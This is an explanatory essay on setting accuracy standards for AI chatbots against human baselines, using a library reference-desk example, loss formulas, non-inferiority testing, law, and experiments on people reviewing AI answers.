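However, one of the added scores came from a harder version of the test, in which the experts had to select every correct option, while Gemini had to select only one. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% when it had to choose a single option and 44% when it had to find every correct one, although the two sets of questions differed slightly. If the harder format lowered the experts' score by a similar amount, adding that score without a correction understated their accuracy by about 15 points.

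The standard requires developers who report no human score to explain why and offer another point of comparison. The two main acceptable reasons are that testing people is infeasible, for example because of cost or legal restrictions, or that human scores would be uninformative because the task is trivial for people or models have already far surpassed experts. Neither reason would justify omitting a human score in most of the library studies. Lai already had the staff's replies to the same 58 emails and could have graded them with a few more days' work.

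## How the choice of baseline changes a decision to deploy

Suppose a public library is deciding whether to put a chatbot, system A, on its website. In a trial, system A answers 85 of 100 questions correctly and 15 wrongly. Its score is well above the 55% that Maryland's librarians scored under the original grading, slightly above the 81% they scored under Dudak's, and below the 90% that Saxton and Richardson found on questions people had actually asked. A salesperson arguing for the chatbot could cite the 55%, and a librarian arguing against it could cite the 90%, both from real research.

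The library can give the chatbot and its own staff the same questions, which removes the part of this conflict that comes from differences in difficulty. That won't settle whether to use 55% or 81%, because both figures come from the same replies. To choose between them, the library has to decide how bad each kind of failure is.

### Putting a price on each failure

One way to do this is to give each kind of failure a cost and add up the total:

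loss = wrong answers × cost of a wrong answer + non-answers × cost of a non-answer.

A wrong answer can do more harm than "I don't know", because the person may act on it instead of asking elsewhere. Suppose a non-answer loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 5. System A loses 15 × 5 = 75 points per 100 questions. Maryland's librarians lose about 39, from 5.7 wrong answers and 10.2 people who got no useful help, if partial answers and referrals lose no points. By this scoring, System A does much worse than the librarians it beat by 30 percentage points. Hernon and McClure's librarians, who gave far more wrong answers, lose about 137.

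Suppose another company offers system B, which gets 70 questions right and 3 wrong, and answers "I don't know" to the other 27. It loses 3 × 5 + 27 = 42 points. System B is 15 percentage points less accurate than system A, but it is the better choice under these penalties, though some other penalties would reverse the order.

| Cost of a wrong answer, in non-answers | System A | System B | Maryland librarians | Hernon and McClure's librarians |
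| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15 | 30 | 16 | 38 |
| 2 | 30 | 33 | 22 | 63 |
| 5 | 75 | 42 | 39 | 137 |
| 10 | 150 | 57 | 67 | 260 |

System B is the better choice if a wrong answer is more than 2.25 times as bad as no answer; below that, System A is. The threshold comes from solving 15c = 3c + 27, where c is how many non-answers are as bad as one wrong answer.

At a penalty of 5, the Maryland librarians narrowly beat system B, with a loss of 39. If the library counts referrals to places outside the library as non-answers, the librarians' loss rises to 46 and system B comes out ahead.

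A service that never answered would lose 100 points at any of these costs, so comparing real services with it is a useful check on the costs. At a cost of 5, the libraries in Hernon and McClure's study would lose more than that, which implies that visitors would have been better off with no reference desk. Anyone who finds that absurd should set the cost of a wrong answer below about 3.5 for questions like the ones in the study.

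The harm a false answer does depends on how it is used. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than a false weight limit for a lift. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, likewise distinguishes fabricated citations in an exploratory memo from those in a brief filed with a court.

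Users make a similar distinction between work and personal use. Besanson and Todeschini (2026), in *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*, surveyed adults in four English-speaking countries in September 2024. Of the 170 who answered both questions, 24.1% called accuracy extremely important in AI tools they used at work, and 8.8% said the same of tools they used in their personal lives. The survey didn't define accuracy or ask about error rates, so its results can't be used to estimate the harm from an error.

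### Why tests should reward "I don't know"

A test that reports only accuracy counts a wrong answer and a non-answer as equally bad, as in the first row of the table above, so system A would score higher. To stop such tests from rewarding guesses, Kalai and his co-authors proposed in 2025 to penalize wrong answers more than "I don't know" and to state the penalty in the question.

The penalty determines how sure a model should be before it answers. A model that is right with probability p loses an average of (1 − p) × 5 points by answering and 1 point by declining, so it should answer only if p is above 80%. If a wrong answer loses c points instead of 5, the threshold is 1 − 1/c.

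System B could be system A with such a threshold. If so, it declined 27 questions, of which system A got 15 right and 12 wrong. System A's 56% success rate on those questions is below 80%, so declining was correct.

Kalai and colleagues use a different scale, on which a correct answer earns 1 point, a non-answer 0 and a wrong answer −L. The threshold becomes L/(1 + L), and costs of 5 and 1 correspond to L = 4. (The 2025 paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech gives a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.)

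They tested the idea on four leading models from 2025, using SimpleQA. In one condition, each model answered a question twice, checked whether its two answers agreed, and declined if they didn't. This reduced wrong answers, but it also reduced accuracy for all four models, so a developer competing on accuracy would have had a reason to reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the same method improved every model's score at every penalty. (With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of declining.)

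The models were also overconfident. Without the double check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though they had been given the rule, so they would have done better by never answering.

Real pairs of models resemble systems A and B. OpenAI published figures for two of its small models on SimpleQA. Artificial Analysis has published accuracy, net scores and hallucination rates for the October 2026 version of its benchmark, and the other shares can be calculated from these. The last column below uses costs of 5 and 1.

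| Model and test | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini, SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 1% | 376 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% | 182 |
| GPT-5, SimpleQA | 49% | 44% | 7% | 227 |
| GPT-5 with the double check, SimpleQA | 42% | 14% | 44% | 114 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 120 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 60 |

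In each pair, the more accurate option has the larger loss. These losses aren't comparable to the librarians', because the questions are hard and the models mostly answered from memory. But they show that choosing the more accurate system can mean choosing the one that misleads people more often.

### Whose performance to compare it with

After setting its costs, the library still has to choose a standard. It has at least five candidates, each suited to a different decision. The expert and unaided user examples in this table are invented.

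| Standard | Decision it suits | Example | Example's loss | System A (75) | System B (42) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incumbent | Replacing a service | The Maryland desk | 39 | Worse | Slightly worse |
| Best available human | Whether one person should ask AI now | Nobody on duty | 100 | Better | Better |
| Expert | Using AI where an expert would otherwise decide | 96 right, 2 wrong, 2 unanswered | 12 | Worse | Worse |
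| User with no help | Offering a tool to the public | 50 right, 35 wrong, 15 unanswered | 190 | Better | Better |
| Fixed tolerance | Uses with a limit on errors, whoever makes them | At most 5% wrong | None | Fails | Passes |

The incumbent is the natural standard when replacing a service, because the difference in loss is the change that users will experience. But if the incumbent is bad, almost any replacement is acceptable by this standard. A comparison with Hernon and McClure's desk would justify installing system A, which misleads 15 people in 100, even though better staff training might have done more good.

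Ethan Mollick, an entrepreneurship professor, proposed the best available human test in *The Best Available Human Standard*, a One Useful Thing essay written when GPT-4 was the leading model. He asks whether the best AI available at a particular time and place would do better than the best human who is able to help. He observes that many people have nobody who can help them.

This test can have different results at different hours in the same library. Suppose 30 of every 100 questions arrive when the Maryland desk is closed and go unanswered. The library's loss is then 0.7 × 39 + 30, or about 57. If system B answers everything, the loss falls to 42, and if the staff work by day and system B by night, it falls to about 40. Using system A at night instead would still reduce the loss to about 50. The library would therefore be wrong to replace its staff with system A, but it should use system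 A at night if nothing better is available.

Some chatbots aren't worth using even when people have nobody to ask. If a wrong answer is more than about 6.7 times as bad as no answer, system A does more harm than giving no answers at all. Mollick was cautious for a similar reason. He didn't think the AI systems of the time could provide education, health care or mental health care well or safely, even though there were too few people to provide them.

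An expert standard suits cases where the AI system's answer would replace an expert's judgment, but "expert" can mean the average expert or the best one. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (Partridge, Janda and colleagues, 2025) asked 122 Australian dermatologists what error rate they would accept. For a tool that supports a dermatologist's diagnosis, 52% wanted an error rate at least as good as the best dermatologist's. For melanoma screening by non-specialists, 38% wanted this, and 32% would accept a tool no better than the average dermatologist or even the worst. Only 16% of those invited replied, so the percentages may not represent the profession. The difference between the two uses is more informative, because the same people answered both questions.

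Requiring an AI system to match the best expert's score usually demands more than equal skill, because the top score in a group is partly luck. If 20 equally skilled dermatologists each have an 85% chance of diagnosing any given case correctly, the best of them will typically score about 91% on 100 cases. An AI system with the same skill would usually score lower than that.

Users with no help are a suitable baseline for a tool meant for the public, such as a symptom checker, as long as real people use the tool in the test, as they did in Bean and colleagues' experiment.

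A fixed tolerance is set without reference to human performance. It suits uses where errors above a certain rate would make the service pointless or dangerous, and tasks that no person currently does. It is also easy to monitor after launch. But the Maryland desk, whose rate of wrong answers was 5.7%, would have failed a 5% limit, and a chatbot could meet that limit by refusing nearly every question. A tolerance for wrong answers therefore has to be combined with a minimum share of questions answered correctly.

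### Reasons to ask more of AI than parity

Some people think an AI system should have to beat the human baseline, perhaps by a wide margin, partly because it can repeat the same error to everyone who asks. If 1,000 librarians each have a 10% chance of believing a false deadline, about 100 will give it out. If one chatbot gives everyone the same answer and has a 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 10% chance that everyone who asks will hear the false deadline.

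The expected number of misled people is the same in both cases, so this argument must also assume that the harm grows faster than the number of errors. This is plausible for an election deadline, but less so for the length of a nautical mile. A neighbour who asked a different librarian can correct a voter who has the wrong date, but a neighbour who asked the same chatbot can't.

Two of the women interviewed in Sweden for *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* feared that an AI system's systematic errors could be catastrophic, but thought that one radiologist who missed a few cancers in a day would do limited harm. However, this compares one radiologist with a system that reads everybody's scans. A fair comparison would include the cancers that all the radiologists miss.

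Fluent wording is another reason. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedging was a poor guide to accuracy, since hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. When models answered questions that lacked necessary context, they mentioned the gap in only 27 of 471 cases.

People may give more warning than AI when they are wrong. *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* reports interviews with 22 health professionals, 17 of whom raised the problem of confident AI errors. One surgeon said that a junior doctor's mistakes usually show in a missed examination or an uncertain voice. These are impressions, and neither study measured how often people hedge their wrong answers. The librarians in Agosto and Anderton's test usually named no source, so their callers had little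 warning either.

If the difference is real, the loss formula can include it. Suppose users check every hedged answer, so that a hedged error does only as much harm as a non-answer. If half of a librarian's errors are hedged, the average loss per error is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3 points. If only a quarter of a chatbot's are, its average loss per error is 4 points. The chatbot's wrong-answer rate must then be a quarter below the librarian's for its errors to do equal harm, so setting a stricter limit on them isn't a double standard.

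Unclear liability can justify caution too. When a chatbot's false answer costs someone money, the library, the company that sold the chatbot and the developer of the underlying model may blame one another. If compensation comes late or not at all, the same error costs the user more. A contract that specifies who pays would address this more directly than requiring higher accuracy.

Defenders of parity reply that a developer can correct an error everywhere at once, while a library has to retrain its staff one by one. This is an advantage, but only if somebody notices the error. Even a fast correction doesn't help people who have already acted on the false answer, and an update can spread new errors just as widely.

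Their other reply is that delay leaves the incumbent's errors in place. If Hernon and McClure's desk handled 1,000 questions a month, delaying system A by six months would mean about 580 more wrong answers and 800 more non-answers. System A would fail a rule that AI must halve the incumbent's loss, because its loss of 75 is more than half the desk's 137, even though it would remove almost half the harm. At the Maryland desk, the same delay would protect the public. How strong this reply is therefore depends on how well the particular incumbent performs, which few organisations have measured.

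### What error rates people say they accept

Surveys suggest that people often hold AI to a stricter standard than humans when they compare the two directly. The question came up in a Copenhagen hospital's radiology department when a new AI tool for diagnosing knee osteoarthritis misclassified its first patient. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) reports that 44 staff at a morning meeting would accept an average error rate of 11.3% from human readers and 6.8% from AI.

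Neither figure was realistic for the AI tool, which had an error rate of 13% in an earlier test. Human readers had error rates of 10% to 14% on a similar task. The staff's standards would have ruled out the tool and disqualified some of their colleagues too.

This was an informal poll at one hospital. Lenskjold and colleagues also excluded one outlier, who would have accepted an error rate of 30% from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person narrows the gap from 4.5 to about 3.3 percentage points.

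A much larger survey found no consistent double standard. Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021), in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, questioned a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany about predictions, such as whether an offender would commit another crime. On average, people estimated that algorithms got about one decision in four wrong, but would accept only error rates 14 to 21 percentage points lower than their estimates. They accepted similar error rates from human experts.

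The surveys' designs may explain part of the difference. The Copenhagen staff answered both questions one after the other, which encouraged them to compare humans with AI. Rebitschek and colleagues randomly assigned each person to questions about either algorithms or experts, so nobody compared the two directly. The tasks and the people also differed, so we can't tell from these surveys how much the design mattered.

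Patients seem to care less about who decides when they have to weigh it against other features. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, patients ranked combinations of features. The error rate and the presence of a second reader mattered far more to them than whether a human or an AI system made the decision, and they hardly cared whether the second reader was human. Yet several commented that doctors shouldn't use AI at all. The women in the Swedish mammography interviews, who discussed the question openly, forgave radiologists' misses much more readily than AI's.

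More recent evidence from Sweden suggests that people want near perfection when the stakes are high. According to the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, researchers sent a survey to 1,000 people in spring 2025, half of them physicians, asking how many cases an AI system could acceptably miss compared with current care. In serious situations such as chest pain, many members of the public wanted no missed cases, while physicians accepted a small margin of error. Only 31% of the public sample replied.

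A demand for no missed cases is hard to use as a standard because an AI system can easily meet it by sending everyone with chest pain to hospital, which would cause many false alarms. The physicians' answers probably reflect this trade-off. None of these surveys asked about factual answers from a chatbot, where people may be more forgiving.

### Testing whether a system is no worse

A library that only requires the chatbot to be as accurate as its staff still has to show that it is. The lack of a significant difference isn't enough, because a small study will usually fail to detect one. If the chatbot and the staff each get 85% right on separate sets of 30 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 18 percentage points in the chatbot's favour to 18 points against it.

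Medical researchers face the same problem when they want to show that a cheaper or more convenient new treatment works about as well as the standard one. Before the trial begins, they set a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of effectiveness they would accept. The new treatment passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies on the acceptable side of the margin.

The margin largely determines the size of the study. If the chatbot and the staff have true accuracies p₁ and p₂, which the planners expect to be equal, and the margin is d, each side needs about

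n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

questions. The 7.85 gives the study an 80% chance of passing a chatbot that is truly as good as the staff, and at most a 2.5% chance of passing one whose deficit is as large as the margin. With both accuracies at 85%, the requirements are as follows.

| Margin | Questions for each side |
| --- | --- |
| 10 percentage points | about 200 |
| 5 percentage points | about 800 |
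| 2 percentage points | about 5,000 |

A study needs fewer questions if the AI and the people it is compared with answer the same ones, because only the questions that one side gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in accuracy. If such questions make up 15% of the total, a margin of 5 points requires about 470 questions. The 470 questions must all be different, unlike those in GAO's 2004 test of Medicare, which repeated a few questions many times.

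The choice of margin depends on what the library gains in return, such as longer hours or lower costs, so it can't be made by statistics alone. A margin for accuracy alone wouldn't reflect the difference between systems A and B. The library could instead set a margin for the loss, or separate margins for accuracy and the wrong-answer rate. People who want AI to do better than parity can require the confidence interval to show a minimum advantage.

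Applying a margin repeatedly can gradually lower accuracy. If the staff score 85% and the library allows a margin of 5 points, a chatbot that scores 81% may pass. A cheaper chatbot that scores 77% may then pass if it is compared with the first chatbot. To prevent this, the library should keep its original human baseline and test each new version against it.

### How the law treats accuracy

Current law offers little guidance on how accurate the library's chatbot should be. The European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and their instructions to state that level. The Act doesn't set a percentage or name a human baseline, and a library's chatbot normally wouldn't count as high-risk.

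European data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, so it covers false statements about people but not most other factual errors, such as a wrong date for women's suffrage in Switzerland. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) describes a case it does cover, in which a Norwegian asked ChatGPT about himself and read, falsely, that he had murdered his children. To reduce such errors, Sweden's data protection authority suggests retrieving information from documents, human review and confidence thresholds. A confidence threshold could turn system A into system B.

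In 2025, Li and colleagues found a patchwork of consumer protection, competition and sector-specific rules in the United States. General rules on negligence can also apply to a chatbot's answers. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Reasonable care is a standard for the airline's conduct, so the airline might still have been liable if the chatbot was usually right, and might not have been liable for a rare error if it had taken enough care.

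Li and colleagues object to making accuracy the main target of regulation. They argue that as systems become more accurate, people trust them more and check them less, so the remaining errors do more damage. In the loss formula, this means the loss from each wrong answer rises as the number of wrong answers falls. If an improved system A gave 10 wrong answers instead of 15, but less checking by users meant that each one added 8 points instead of 5, its loss would rise from 75 to 80. Their argument is theoretical and doesn't establish that the effect is this large. Measuring the effect requires experiments on how well people catch an AI system's errors.

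## Experiments in which people review AI answers

A person who checks a chatbot's answers can correct errors, but can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. In experiments that scored people, AI systems and the two together, the combination did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Gains were most likely when people were better at the task than the AI system, or when they judged only the cases where its confidence was lowest.

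### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose an AI system answers a share e of questions wrongly. The reviewer's catch rate, d, is the share of those wrong answers that the reviewer puts right. The spoiling rate, f, is the share of correct answers that the reviewer makes wrong. After review, the error rate is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f.

The first term is the errors the reviewer missed, and the second is the errors the reviewer added. If the AI system is wrong 10% of the time, and the reviewer catches 40% of its errors but changes 5% of its correct answers to wrong ones, the final error rate is 6% + 4.5%, or 10.5%. The reviewer has made the answers slightly worse because the AI system gave nine times as many correct answers as wrong ones.

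Review reduces errors only if ed is greater than (1 − e)f, where e is the AI system's error rate, d is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f is the share of its correct answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. For a reviewer who corrects half of all errors, the maximum f at which review still helps falls as the AI system improves.

| AI system's error rate | Spoiling rate above which review does harm |
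| --- | --- |
| 20% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 0.5% |

The same condition implies that a reviewer helps only if the AI system's error rate is above f / (d + f). This threshold is 11% for the reviewer who catches 40% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of correct ones.

But a reviewer's catch and spoiling rates will change with the AI system. A better system's errors are probably harder to spot, which would lower the catch rate. Reviewers may also overrule it less often, which would lower the spoiling rate too.

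A reviewer who can't find the right answer can still help by deleting a wrong one. In the library example, a wrong answer loses 5 points and a non-answer loses 1, so deleting a wrong answer saves 4 points and deleting a correct one loses 1. If the AI system is wrong 5% of the time, a reviewer who deletes half of its wrong answers can delete up to about 10.5% of its correct ones before the losses outweigh the gains. That is four times the limit for a reviewer who replaces answers. In the experiments below, reviewers mostly had to give a verdict or a diagnosis and got no credit for deletions, so the results may understate the value of this kind of review.

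### Averages across many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. People with AI outscored people alone by 0.64, but scored 0.23 lower than people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

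The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI system performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both, scoring 0.46 higher than people alone. When the AI system was better, adding a person lowered its score by 0.54. Tasks with a fixed set of options, such as true or false, showed losses on average. Tasks in which people created something showed a gain of 0.19, but this could be due to chance.

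One of the included studies used the same design for several tasks, and its AI system was right 73% of the time on each of these two tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the bird images, the error rate fell from 27% to 10%, so people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI system's errors. On the hotel reviews, the error rate rose to 31%, so people must have changed at least 5% of the system's right answers to wrong ones, and more if they corrected any errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgment, but they didn't test this explanation.

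In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) later analyzed studies of generative AI, the kind that powers chatbots. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (by 0.35).

Only 171 of the 1,955 results, or 9%, include a score for the AI system alone. Without that score, the other results can show only whether AI helped people, not whether people helped the AI. People and AI together did better when they handled different parts of the task, though other features of those experiments may explain this. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each step.

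Comparing with the better of the two is a demanding test, because researchers pick the higher score after seeing both, and that score may be partly luck. Where the law or an organisation's policy requires a person to decide, the relevant comparison is between that person with and without AI, and on average AI helps. A library that could publish a chatbot's answers unreviewed also needs to know whether its staff would improve them.

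### Checking claims and headlines

Most of the experiments in these averages didn't test factual questions. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested factual claims and published enough detail to estimate both rates. They paid 80 people to judge 20 claims each as true or false. The claims came from a collection written to fool people, so they were hard to judge. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, judged 78% of them correctly.

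Each group saw something different alongside the claims. In this table, people's judgments count as corrections of ChatGPT's verdict, even in the groups that didn't see that verdict.

| What people saw | Catch rate | Spoiling rate | Error rate after review | AI error rate above which review would help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The claim only | 49% | 39% | 42% | 44% |
| Wikipedia passages | 54% | 21% | 27% | 28% |
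| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 35% | 13% | 24% | 27% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 56% | 27% | 31% | 33% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 43% | 13% | 23% | 23% |

The last two columns are calculated from the formula, so they can differ by a point or two from the accuracy Si and colleagues measured. No group had a lower error rate than ChatGPT's 22%. Each group had 16 people, so some of these differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that review helped.

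People who read wrong explanations from ChatGPT caught fewer than half of its errors, which is worse than chance. Errors about true-or-false claims are also unusually easy to correct, because rejecting a wrong verdict gives the right one. If a chatbot gives the wrong year for women's suffrage, the reviewer has to notice the error and then find the right year.

When people did catch a wrong explanation, it was most often because it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected a claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but gave details that confirmed both. Newer models probably make fewer such obvious mistakes, so a reviewer who relies on spotting them would catch fewer wrong explanations.

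Reviewers were also less accurate than the AI alone when the work was broken into steps. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), 233 people checked claims with AI advice, intermediate steps and supporting documents. They were right 66% of the time, compared with 70% for the AI system.

AI verdicts can also affect people who are only reading the news. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested this by showing 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw a fact-check by ChatGPT or by people. The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones.

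Fact-checks by people raised discernment by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's fact-checks didn't raise it, even though they correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines, probably because ChatGPT did badly on the true ones. It confirmed three, called four false, and gave no clear verdict on the other 13. Human fact-checks helped almost entirely by making people more willing to believe true headlines.

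Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by about 13 points. Belief in the two false headlines on which it gave no clear verdict rose by 9 points, and readers who are told that a story is possible but unconfirmed may take that as mild support. Both estimates rest on very few headlines, and a current model that can search the web would presumably confirm far more of the true ones.

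DeVerna and colleagues compared people who saw AI fact-checks with people who saw none. These changes therefore show how much a wrong verdict can affect what people believe, and they aren't catch or spoiling rates.

Reviewers can also trust AI too little. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), about 2,000 Americans judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and earned a bonus for each right answer. The experiment took place in September 2024. Participants could search the web, and for some statements they also saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that the statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates to match how often such statements were actually true.

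People were right 68.9% of the time without the AI estimate and 72.3% with it. They would have been right 73.3% of the time if they had always followed GPT-4o. In an earlier round with 1,501 other people, those with AI help were right 73.5% of the time. People with AI therefore did about as well as the AI alone, but spent about 45 seconds on each statement.

The average combines two opposite effects. When GPT-4o's estimate was 50%, no better than a coin toss, people were right 62% of the time. When its estimate was close to 0% or 100%, they would have done better to accept it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute most of this loss to people's overconfidence in their own findings or beliefs. In the earlier round, 29% of the statements that people called definitely false were true.

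### Doctors with AI advice

Medical experiments test reviewers who know the subject well. The best-known early one is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, 50 doctors, half of them with access to GPT-4, worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

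The doctors had to decide what to ask GPT-4 and what to do with its replies, rather than check a finished answer. Members of the public who consulted chatbots about medical scenarios had a similar task. Goh and colleagues suggested that some doctors may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, but the trial didn't test either idea. GPT-4 is also long out of date.

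Later trials have found clearer benefits from giving doctors AI, but still no clear advantage for doctors with AI over AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, summarises two of these trials. In one, a 2025 trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it but took longer, and they didn't clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

The other trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, responded to Goh's result by giving doctors a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate on the diagnosis. Doctors did better with it than with conventional resources, whether they got its opinion before or after forming their own. Again, doctors using the AI didn't clearly outperform the AI alone.

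People with less experience can gain much more. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with access to a language model put the right diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. The trial doesn't show that a student could improve a model's answers.

In OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a test of AI answers to health questions, physicians improved the answers of older models but not those of newer ones. The review formula predicts this if newer models make fewer errors for physicians to catch, while physicians still make some changes for the worse.

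All these trials used errors the AI system made on its own. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested how well doctors catch deliberately inserted errors. In mid-2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the physicians, the recommendations for three of the six cases contained the inserted errors.

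Physicians given error-free recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given the planted errors. If the second group did as well as the first on their three unaltered cases, they were right on about 62% of the altered ones. The researchers' adjusted estimate of the difference between the groups is larger and implies about 54%. The physicians therefore probably caught between 54% and 62% of the errors, well above the 35% for Si's participants.

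The first group was wrong in 9.5% of cases even though the recommendations it received had no errors. If 9.5% is taken as the spoiling rate, review by these physicians would reduce errors only when the AI system is wrong in more than about 13% to 15% of cases.

This is a rough estimate. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so some of those counted as catching an error never saw it. Errors in half of the cases could also have made physicians more suspicious than they would be in ordinary use, where most answers are right.

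### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. In the formula, automation bias lowers the catch rate. Overconfidence, which Agarwal and colleagues found, raises the spoiling rate, and both can occur in the same group of reviewers.

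*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a study in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no AI advice. Junior staff and non-specialists were more likely to agree with wrong advice, and people deferred more when an answer was harder to check. This is a problem for help desks because staff may be least inclined to question the answers that most need review.

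#### Answering first

One proposed remedy is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI system's, so that they have something to compare it with. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which this reduced over-reliance.

Having people answer before they see the AI's advice doesn't always prevent it from misleading them. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists and other medical experts estimated what share of the cells in a tissue sample were tumour cells, then saw AI advice and could revise their estimates. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their estimate to agree with the AI about whether the share was above or below 25%, an important threshold. These changes corrected 29 errors and introduced 38, a net increase of nine.

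*Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give to language models, notes that forcing people to think first made automation bias worse in some studies. Answering first also requires most of the work that the chatbot was supposed to save. A library may find it worth the time for a few important questions, but hardly for all of them.

#### Seeing sources instead of a verdict

Showing reviewers the evidence without the AI system's conclusion has worked better. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people judge whether sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI system built for the task searched the web and judged the same sentences. The researchers tested nine ways of showing people the system's work, using the sentences it was least certain about.

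When people saw only the search results and quotations, they were right on 79% of the sentences the AI system had judged correctly, compared with 71% for people without help. On the sentences it had misjudged, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help. This was the only version that raised people's accuracy when the AI system was right without lowering it when the system was wrong.

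Adding the AI system's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to between 84% and 86% on the sentences the system had judged correctly, but significantly lowered their accuracy on the ones it had misjudged. People trusted the system more whether or not it was right, so their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve.

Si's results fit this pattern. People who saw passages caught 54% of ChatGPT's errors, while those who saw its explanation caught 35%. But reading the passages took about 2.5 minutes per claim instead of one, and people who saw only passages also wrongly rejected more of ChatGPT's correct verdicts. Showing people arguments for both sides had a similar drawback, because ChatGPT could argue convincingly for the wrong side.

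#### Judging only the doubtful cases

The most successful remedy was to give people only the sentences on which the AI was least confident. Jain and colleagues ran their AI system 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and used the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. They accepted its verdict when confidence was above 62% and gave people the other 280 sentences.

| Who judged the 280 doubtful sentences | Correct on those 280 | Correct on all 1,918 |
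| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI system | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| A majority of people without help | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| A majority of people who saw search results and quotations | 84.5% | 91.3% |

Individuals who judged all the sentences without help were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote raised this only to 80.6%. So people who were clearly less accurate than the AI system overall could still improve its results, because they did better on the sentences that were hardest for it.

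The formula shows why. The AI system was wrong on about 40% of the doubtful sentences. An individual who saw the evidence caught 64% of those errors and changed 21% of the correct verdicts to wrong ones, which improved accuracy overall because there were so many errors to catch. On the other 1,638 sentences, the AI system was wrong only about 8% of the time, so a person who caught the same share of errors would have lowered accuracy if they changed more than about 5% of the correct verdicts.

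The 91.3% figure somewhat overstates how much one reviewer could help, because several people judged each doubtful sentence. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be slightly smaller on new ones.

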